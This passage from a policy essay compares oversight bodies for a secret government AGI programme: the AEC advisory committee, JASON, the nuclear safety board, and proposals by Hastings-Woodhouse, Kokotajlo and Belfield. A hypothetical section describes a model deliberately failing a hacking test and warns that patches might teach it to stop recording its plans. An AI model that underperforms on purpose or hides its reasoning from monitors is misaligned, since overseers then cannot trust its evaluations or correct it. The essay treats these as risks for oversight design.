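Secret programmes have had independent scientific advisers before. *A Report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952) explains that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 provided for nine civilians, appointed by the president, to advise the new Atomic Energy Commission on scientific and technical matters. Their hardest case came in October 1949, weeks after the United States announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. The commission asked them whether it should make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which might be hundreds of times more powerful.

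The eight members of the General Advisory Committee (1949) who attended unanimously opposed developing the hydrogen bomb, although they gave it a better than even chance of working within five years. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, the chairman, thought the country should never build it. They feared it might become a weapon of genocide, and they argued that existing atomic bombs were enough to deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought a foreign test would probably be detectable even without inspections. The whole committee also asked the government to declassify enough information for a public statement.

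The commission then split. Its chairman, Lilienthal (1949), reported in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, a memorandum to President Truman, that three of the five commissioners opposed the bomb. The other two wanted to approach Moscow secretly first and go ahead with the bomb if that failed.

Truman went ahead, announcing on 31 January 1950 that the commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, as quoted by the Nuclear Museum. According to The New York Review of Books, this was the most low-key way of putting it, and in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort. Foster recalls in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* that Truman also told the commission to set the pace jointly with the Defense Department. The commission, most of whose members had opposed the bomb, therefore no longer controlled its pace alone.

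This precedent shows how expert advice can reach a president, but not how to make him follow it. However, the advisers objected mainly on moral and strategic grounds, not because they had found the work technically unsafe, and an elected president has a better claim than physicists to decide such things. It is also not clear that Truman was wrong. The physicist Andrei Sakharov later wrote that the Soviet government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would avoid part of this problem by ruling only on safety.

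Oppenheimer lost his security clearance after advising against the hydrogen bomb. At his hearing in 1954, the government's lawyer asked him about a statement he had signed saying that the country should never produce the bomb. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints the exchange. The commission cited his character and associations, not his views on the bomb, but any adviser who read the transcript could see the danger of opposing a weapon the government wanted.

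JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with clearances, has had more independence. Since 1960 its members have spent part of their summers working on problems for the government, many of them secret, and they choose their own successors. In 1967 four of them advised against using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency ended its contract with the group after JASON refused to accept members chosen by the agency, and another Pentagon office took over the funding. The Pentagon dropped JASON again in 2019, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons stepped in to fund it. Having several possible funders therefore protected the group better than relying on one would have.

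An independent group of distinguished scientists can still miss a particular danger. In a 2017 report for the Pentagon, JASON played down fears that AI posed an existential threat. It traced those fears to predictions about AGI, which was then a small area of research. A classified AI programme that relied on JASON then might have had excellent reviewers who thought loss of control was hardly worth checking for.

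The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is closest to what Hastings-Woodhouse has in mind. Congress created it in 1988 to oversee safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons plants. It has up to five members, who must be respected experts in nuclear safety. The president nominates them with help from a list kept by the National Academy of Sciences, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The department must let the board in and answer its recommendations, but it can reject them. In 2018 the department issued an order that restricted the board's access to information and staff. Congress responded by strengthening the board's rights in law, which suggests that an expert body can survive an unfriendly department if Congress is paying attention.

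### Letting more people look

Kokotajlo's plan would let far more people see safety evidence. In his AI Futures Project essay, he proposes that chief executives promise never to train AGI in secret, and that companies and the government adopt rules that make the promise hard to break. Once a company's models reached a certain score, it would publish its internal systems' best results. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally. It would also publish its safety case and invite comments, and employees could criticise the case online without asking permission.

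Kokotajlo's plan would do far more than any other proposal to improve understanding of the risks. But the same few people would still make the decisions, as he acknowledges, so outsiders could stop them only by embarrassing them. He also wrote the plan with companies in mind, and a government could end most of it by classifying the project. An employee who then criticised the safety case online might go to prison.

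As a compromise, the programme could give security clearances to, say, 50 outside safety researchers from universities, nonprofits and the public testing institutes, who could examine the model and the safety case without telling the public. It would have to choose them early. If a clearance takes six months, a researcher nominated on the first day of a 120-day run will get hers about two months after the run ends. The researchers would also need a legal right to see the model, like the safety board's right to enter nuclear plants, because a clearance alone doesn't give them a need to know. Without that right, a manager could stop inviting reviewers who found problems.

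Belfield considers three ways for governments in an allied partnership to make decisions: by consensus, by one vote each, or by votes weighted by contribution, as at the International Monetary Fund. He expects the United States to reject all three because they could lead to deadlock or allow it to be outvoted. Allies would instead be consulted and have the right to leave. To keep them informed, the project would have to produce risk assessments before training and test results before release, and several governments could read these documents.

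His separate plan for an international agreement on chips would give partners more power. The hardware for a large training run would start only after every party had approved the run with a cryptographic key. If the partnership adopted this rule, a single ally could prevent a run, so Washington would probably refuse.

Belfield suggests limiting the harm of secrecy by encouraging internal debate like that at RAND in the 1950s. RAND is an awkward model because Ellsberg and his colleagues, despite their brilliant debates, shared a false belief in the missile gap and needed better information from outside to correct it.

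| Proposal or body | Does the warning reach someone who understands it? | Can that person stop the work? | Does it survive a leader who wants speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency line like CRITIC | Only if specialists receive it | No | Partly: leaders can't easily claim ignorance |
| Pause by technical staff | Yes | Yes, for about an hour | Doubtful if staff fear punishment |
| Expert board with binding authority | Yes, if it has the right members | Yes | Yes, unless the leader can replace the members |
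| Audit and risk monitoring | Yes | No | Only if a stronger body uses the findings |
| Kokotajlo's disclosure rules | Yes, thousands of people | No | Not if the government classifies the project |
| Cleared outside researchers | Yes | No | Only with a legal right of access |
| Allied partnership | Probably | No, though allies can leave | Partly: allies can withhold money and chips |
| General Advisory Committee | Yes | No | No |
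| JASON | It depends on the subject | No | Partly: it found other customers |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Yes, for nuclear safety | No | Partly, with help from Congress |

### What would change for the engineer

The engineer in the earlier example found that a model had planned to fail a hacking test in 3 of 200 attempts. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, she would call the designated colleague without having to persuade her manager. The run would stop, and within an hour she would be explaining the logs to people whose job was to understand them. They could repeat the test 5,000 times. If 1.5% is the true rate, they should find about 75 more cases, enough to study what triggers the behaviour.

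The board would then have to decide whether, in these 75 cases, the model was pursuing a lasting aim of avoiding restrictions or imitating stories about AI from its training data. The quickest fix would be to train it until such plans disappeared from its logs. But Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty patches can reinforce bad behaviour, and a model might learn to stop writing its plans down. A sensible board would therefore ask for evidence that the cause had gone, and might have to wait months for it.

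If the programme had no board, only outside researchers with security clearances, the engineer could still get a competent second opinion, but training would continue while they worked. If it had only an emergency line, her message might reach the White House the same day but then be left with an official who had never heard of a model failing a test on purpose. Kokotajlo's rules would let thousands of researchers repeat her test at a company but would not let her show them a classified model.

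### Delay, leaks and capture

Supporters of a fast programme would object that these safeguards take too long. If each of the four reviews took two weeks, every new model would arrive eight weeks later, which is most of a three-month lead. A board that insisted on a complete safety case might also stop the project indefinitely. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that her rules would delay AGI until researchers make scientific breakthroughs, and writes that the project should prepare for the delay. She also relies on the advantage described earlier, that a single project has no domestic rivals. Her reply is convincing if the geopolitics division finds that China is far behind or willing to stop too. If China is close and will not stop, the board would have to weigh the danger of an unsafe model against the danger of losing the lead to China, and it has expertise only in the first.

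More reviewers also mean more possible leaks. Using the earlier rough figure of one spy per thousand staff, adding 50 outside researchers to a programme of 1,000 raises the chance of at least one spy from 63% to 65%, a small added risk in return for 50 more critics. In a programme of 50 people, it would double the chance from 5% to 10%. Outside review therefore adds the most risk to the most secretive projects, which probably also need it most. In the AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo says that officials will exaggerate the harm from disclosure, and that the arguments in a safety case would not help a rival build a model faster.

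The risk of capture is harder to address. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the closest example of a binding board that Hastings-Woodhouse could find. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause. Congress could pass a law protecting an AI board's members from dismissal, but the Supreme Court has been expanding the president's power to remove officials, so the protection might not survive a court challenge. A president could also argue that Congress can't let a committee overrule the commander-in-chief on a weapon.

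Her design does remove a president's incentive to leave seats empty, because the project needs the board's approval to go forward. At the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, by contrast, vacancies mean fewer people to object while the plants keep running. To get round the AI board, a president would have to appoint compliant members, whom the Senate could reject, or break the law openly.

Congress would need to create the board before a project starts, because a president already racing to develop AI has little reason to sign a bill that gives up the power to continue. Even then, the president could veto the bill, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.
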